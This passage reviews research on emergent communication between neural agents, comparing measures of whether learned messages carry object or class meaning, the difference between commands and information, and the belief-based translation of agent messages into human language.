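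The noise result shows that the agents can succeed without recognising objects, but they may still use some information about objects. In the game with different photographs, the two agents' pictures share only the kind of thing shown and its usual features, such as a typical colour. The agents succeeded 83 per cent of the time, so the symbols must have conveyed some of this. Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the representations do not capture conceptual properties at all therefore seems a little too strong for this version of the game.

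### Conditions that favour recognisable content

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, looked for conditions that make messages more about objects. Their listener has to find the target among 128 small photographs from ten classes, using a message of up to five symbols. It ranks the photographs by how well they fit the message. If a message means "car", other cars should rank high too, but if it is an arbitrary code for one photograph, they should be scattered through the ranking.

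On average, 13.7 photographs in each game belong to the target's class. Mihai and Hare counted how many of these reached the top five and calculated their average rank. They say the count would be close to 1 for a purely arbitrary code, but random ordering would put another 0.4 in the top five, so 1.4 is a better baseline.

| Network that processes the photographs | What the agents see | Target ranked first | Same class in top five | Average rank of class |
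|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand to classify photographs | Same photograph | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Learned during the game | Same photograph | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Trained beforehand | Independently altered copies | 48% | 2.14 | 38.1 |
| Learned during the game | Independently altered copies | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| Arbitrary code | | | 1.4 | 60 |
| Ranking entirely by class, with the target first | | | 5 | 7.35 |

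When the agents learned to see during the game, their messages were close to an arbitrary code. Cropping the photographs and distorting their colours separately for each agent made the messages more about the class, presumably because exact details no longer matched. Giving the speaker rotated and noisy photographs and having it also work out the rotation had a similar effect, raising the count from 1.58 to 2.05.

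These gains came with lower success, and every count is much closer to 1.4 than to 5. Photographs of the same class also share simple features. If most ships appear on blue water, a message meaning "mostly blue" would move other ships up the ranking. But the measure is based on the listener's own choices, so it is more relevant here than one based only on what the speaker sends.

The agents' visual training also affects what the messages convey. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, used 64 objects that differed in colour, size and shape. They trained the agents' visual networks beforehand to emphasise one of these attributes. On a scale where 1 means that the messages identify an attribute completely, the emphasised attribute scored 0.868 on average and the others 0.468. The speaker's emphasis mattered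 more than the listener's. The messages were about as informative about the listener's choices as about the speaker's objects, so the listener was using roughly the information that the speaker encoded.

Messages can also change how a listener processes images. Ohmer and colleagues let a new listener's visual network keep learning while the listener learned a trained speaker's code, and the network became better at representing the attribute that the messages described. A listener may therefore learn to group things the way its speaker does, even if people would group them differently.

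### Do inputs with the same message resemble each other?

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, propose a minimum requirement for a meaningful code, which they call semantic consistency. Two inputs that get the same message should on average be more alike than two random inputs. If $S(x)$ is the speaker's message for input $x$, the condition is

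$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \,\big|\, S(x_1)=S(x_2)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\big].$$

Equivalently, inputs that share a message must have a lower variance, on average, than all the inputs together. For example, suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 10 and 11, all equally common. Their variance is 25.25. The table compares two codes with two symbols each.

| Inputs that share a symbol | Average variance within a symbol | Best success in choosing between two inputs | Best squared error in naming the number |
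|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, and 10 with 11 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0 with 11, and 1 with 10 | 25.25 | 75% | 25.25 |

Only the code that groups neighbouring numbers is semantically consistent. But if the listener has to choose between the target and another number drawn at random, both codes do equally well. The other number gets a different symbol half the time, and the listener guesses the rest of the time. If the listener has to reproduce the number, its best answer is the average of the numbers that share the symbol. With the inconsistent code, that average is 5.5 whichever symbol it receives.

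Ben Zion and colleagues prove this more generally for a listener that can learn any rule. In the reconstruction game, where the listener reproduces the input, every optimal code is semantically consistent, provided that the speaker can learn at least one consistent code. In the discrimination game, where the listener chooses among candidates, a speaker only has to use all its messages equally often for its code to be optimal, so the inputs that share a message can be unrelated. They regard this as theoretical support for the earlier finding that agents in discrimination games can communicate about noise.

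They also trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and of handwritten digits. As a baseline, they kept the number of inputs per message the same but shuffled which inputs got which message.

| Pictures | Game | Variance within messages | Shuffled baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
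| Digits | Discrimination | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| Digits | Discrimination between different digits | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

The reconstruction codes were more consistent, as predicted, but the discrimination codes were also more consistent than their baselines. The theory shows only that an inconsistent code can be optimal, and training evidently doesn't have to find one. Task success is a poor guide to consistency. With shapes, the discrimination agents found the target among 41 candidates 62 per cent of the time, and the reconstruction agents 32 per cent.

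The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. The agents in that row always had to distinguish the target from pictures of other digits. Their messages improved most over the baseline at identifying a single digit, yet had the smallest reduction in variance. Two handwritten sevens can look quite different, so similarity between pictures isn't the same as similarity in meaning. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two broadly go together. Like context independence, the measure describes only the speaker's code.

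### Commands and information

A symbol can have a clear effect on a listener without giving it any information about the world. If "left" always makes the listener turn left, the symbol may work as an order. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky argue that the usual design encourages this, because the message goes directly into the network that chooses actions and the speaker can use it to dictate the best action. Training losses that reward the listener for changing its behaviour immediately may add to the problem. They point out that people take in a great deal of information every day but seldom change what they are doing because of it.

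They propose a criterion for information: a listener that is told about something outside its view should act exactly as it would if it could see it, provided the speaker is as reliable as the listener's own eyes. This idea guided the design of their listener, which turns each message into a belief before it chooses an action. None of their experiments tests the criterion by comparing how a listener acts when it is told something with how it acts when it sees it.

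They concede that in their two-corridor game it hardly matters whether a message means "go left" or "the flag is down the left corridor". If the listener knows its position, one could distinguish the two meanings by starting it on the opposite side of the map, so that the same corridor is on its right. A listener that takes the message as a command would still turn left, while one that takes it as the flag's location would turn right.

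Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky also turned the listener's beliefs into pictures. As the listener learns to compress what it sees into a short list of numbers, it learns a decoder that recreates the view from them. They applied this decoder to the belief formed after a message to get a rough image of what the listener expected. When they followed one symbol through training, the early pictures showed only the general appearance of the game. Later ones linked the symbol to the flag in the right-hand corridor.

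Even after training, the pictures were coarse, showing part of the path that led to success as well as the flag. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky explain that only the flag's position on the map ever changed, so training didn't require the listener to separate the flag from the corridor around it. They expect more varied maps to produce more specific beliefs.

They present the pictures as a solution to the problem of interpreting what a listener understands. This is partly justified, because the listener chooses its actions from the same belief that the decoder turns into a picture. However, the listener learns its beliefs by predicting its own future observations. If a message meant "go left", the listener would go left and see the left corridor, so it would learn to expect that corridor. The picture could therefore look the same whether the message was a command or information about the flag.

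### Messages about colour and direction

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, a navigator with a camera has to reach a series of coloured cylinders in realistic indoor scenes. A second agent can't move but has a map that shows the cylinders and the navigator. The navigator knows the colour of its current goal, and both agents send messages at every step.

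When the messages were two freely chosen numbers, a probe identified the goal's colour, one of eight, from the navigator's message 69.7 per cent of the time. Another probe used the map agent's reply to identify which of four ranges of angle the goal lay in, and was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the messages were built from two words, the map agent's replies fell into three groups. One mostly meant that the goal was behind the navigator or out of sight, another that it was close in front, and the third that it was farther ahead.

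These findings describe what each agent put into its messages. As the listener, the navigator went forward most often after the reply for a goal farther ahead, and it never followed that reply by declaring that it had found the goal. This fits the mapping, but the goal's position affects both the reply and what the navigator sees, so the counts alone don't prove that the reply caused the action.

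Task performance is better evidence. In tasks with three goals, the pair with two-word messages found 70 per cent of the goals, as did a single agent with both the map and the camera. A navigator alone found 26 per cent. The map agent's own input doesn't show which goal comes next, so the pair could hardly have done this well unless the map agent used the navigator's message about colour.

The researchers also put an incorrect goal in the scene without adding it to the map. The share of goals found dropped to 29 per cent. This supports their conclusion, drawn from the test with random messages, that the navigator relies on its camera once it sees a goal.

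### Translating a message by the belief it produces

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) try to translate agents' messages into human language. There are no bilingual texts to learn from, so they need another way to decide when a message and a phrase mean the same thing. They describe a semantic approach, which defines a message's meaning as the belief it gives the listener about what the speaker sees, and a pragmatic approach, which defines it as the behaviour the message produces.

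Their example has three shapes, and the listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. One language has a name for each shape, while the other can only say whether a shape has few or many sides. Suppose the target is a large hexagon. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but the many-sided shapes differ in size, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. Translating it as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever but gives it a false belief about the shape.

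Andreas and colleagues choose beliefs because they want people to understand the agents as well as work with them. For a message $z$, a speaker's observation $x_a$ and a listener's observation $x_b$, the belief is

$$\beta(z,x_b) = p(x_a \mid z,x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a,x_b)}\,.$$

One method translates a message into the phrase that would give the listener the most similar belief about the speaker's situation. It compares the two beliefs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations in which the message and the phrase are likely. Suppose a car is equally likely to be inside or outside an intersection, and sends message $z$ with probability 0.9 when inside and 0.2 when outside. A listener that receives $z$ then believes the car is inside with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

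| Human phrase | Probability if inside | Probability if outside | Belief that the car is inside | Divergence from $z$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossing" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| "Waiting" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 1.25 |

"Crossing" is clearly the better translation. Andreas and colleagues also prove that preserving the listener's beliefs limits the harm to its behaviour. If the listener always chooses the best action for its belief and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of at most $D$ lowers average reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. For "crossing", this limit is about 0.05. Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

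One test of the method used a game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to avoid a collision. A model of a human listener received a translated message and had to pick which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57 per cent of the time with these translations, 50 per cent with random translations and 77 per cent with a human speaker's own words. So the translations conveyed only a little about the speaker's situation. In games about colours and birds, the method did better than two simpler methods.

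The formula contains the speaker's probabilities but nothing from the listener's network, so the translations would be the same even if the listener ignored every message. It gives the belief that an ideal listener would form, and Andreas and colleagues say that neither their agents nor people generally calculate such beliefs explicitly. To learn what a particular listener takes a message to mean, one would have to compare the translation with what that listener does after receiving the message.

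### Is using a message the same as understanding it?

If the meaning of a message is the behaviour it produces, a listener that uses messages to reach its goals understands them fully. Andreas and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Gauthier and Mordatch on goal-driven language learning as an example of this pragmatic approach. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can test it directly by changing a message and recording the listener's actions.

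The obvious objection is that a lookup table would qualify. A table that pairs "left" with turning left and "right" with turning right could solve the game of two corridors, but few people would say it understands where the flag is. Such a table is an extreme case of what Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky call commands. Andreas and colleagues object instead that translations chosen for their effect on behaviour can leave people with false beliefs about an agent.

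The pragmatic approach can address part of this, because it defines meaning by the listener's actions given both the message and its observation. A lookup table would need an entry for every combination of the two. That is feasible with two corridors but not with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. A listener that responds sensibly in new situations must have learned something more general than a lookup table.

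In the noise experiment, the agents succeeded on up to 95 per cent of random vectors, though they had never received any in training. They had learned a general rule, but it had little to do with objects. Success in a new situation therefore helps show what the listener takes a message to mean only if the possible meanings call for different actions in that situation. If cats were usually the darker picture in training, the test should include a pale cat next to something dark.

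Longer tasks are a milder test. The researchers trained the embodied agents with three goals and then tested them with five. Pairs that used two-word messages found 52 per cent of the goals, and pairs that sent free numbers found 26 per cent. The difference suggests that the two-word code was more robust, but every step still involved the same kinds of messages about colour and direction.

Pairing agents with new partners tests something else: whether a code works outside the pair that developed it. Ohmer and colleagues' new listeners had to be trained on each speaker's code, after which they averaged at least 92 per cent success, where guessing would give 33. Failure without that training would not have shown a lack of understanding either, since someone who understands English perfectly may not understand Finnish.

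Translation makes a fairer test possible. Andreas and colleagues replayed recorded games by human drivers, translated the human's messages into the agents' code, and gave them to a trained agent driving the other car. The agent's average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 when a random message from the agents' code replaced each human one. With another trained agent as its partner, the reward was 1.93. The agent could evidently use some of what the human drivers had said, although it had never played with them.
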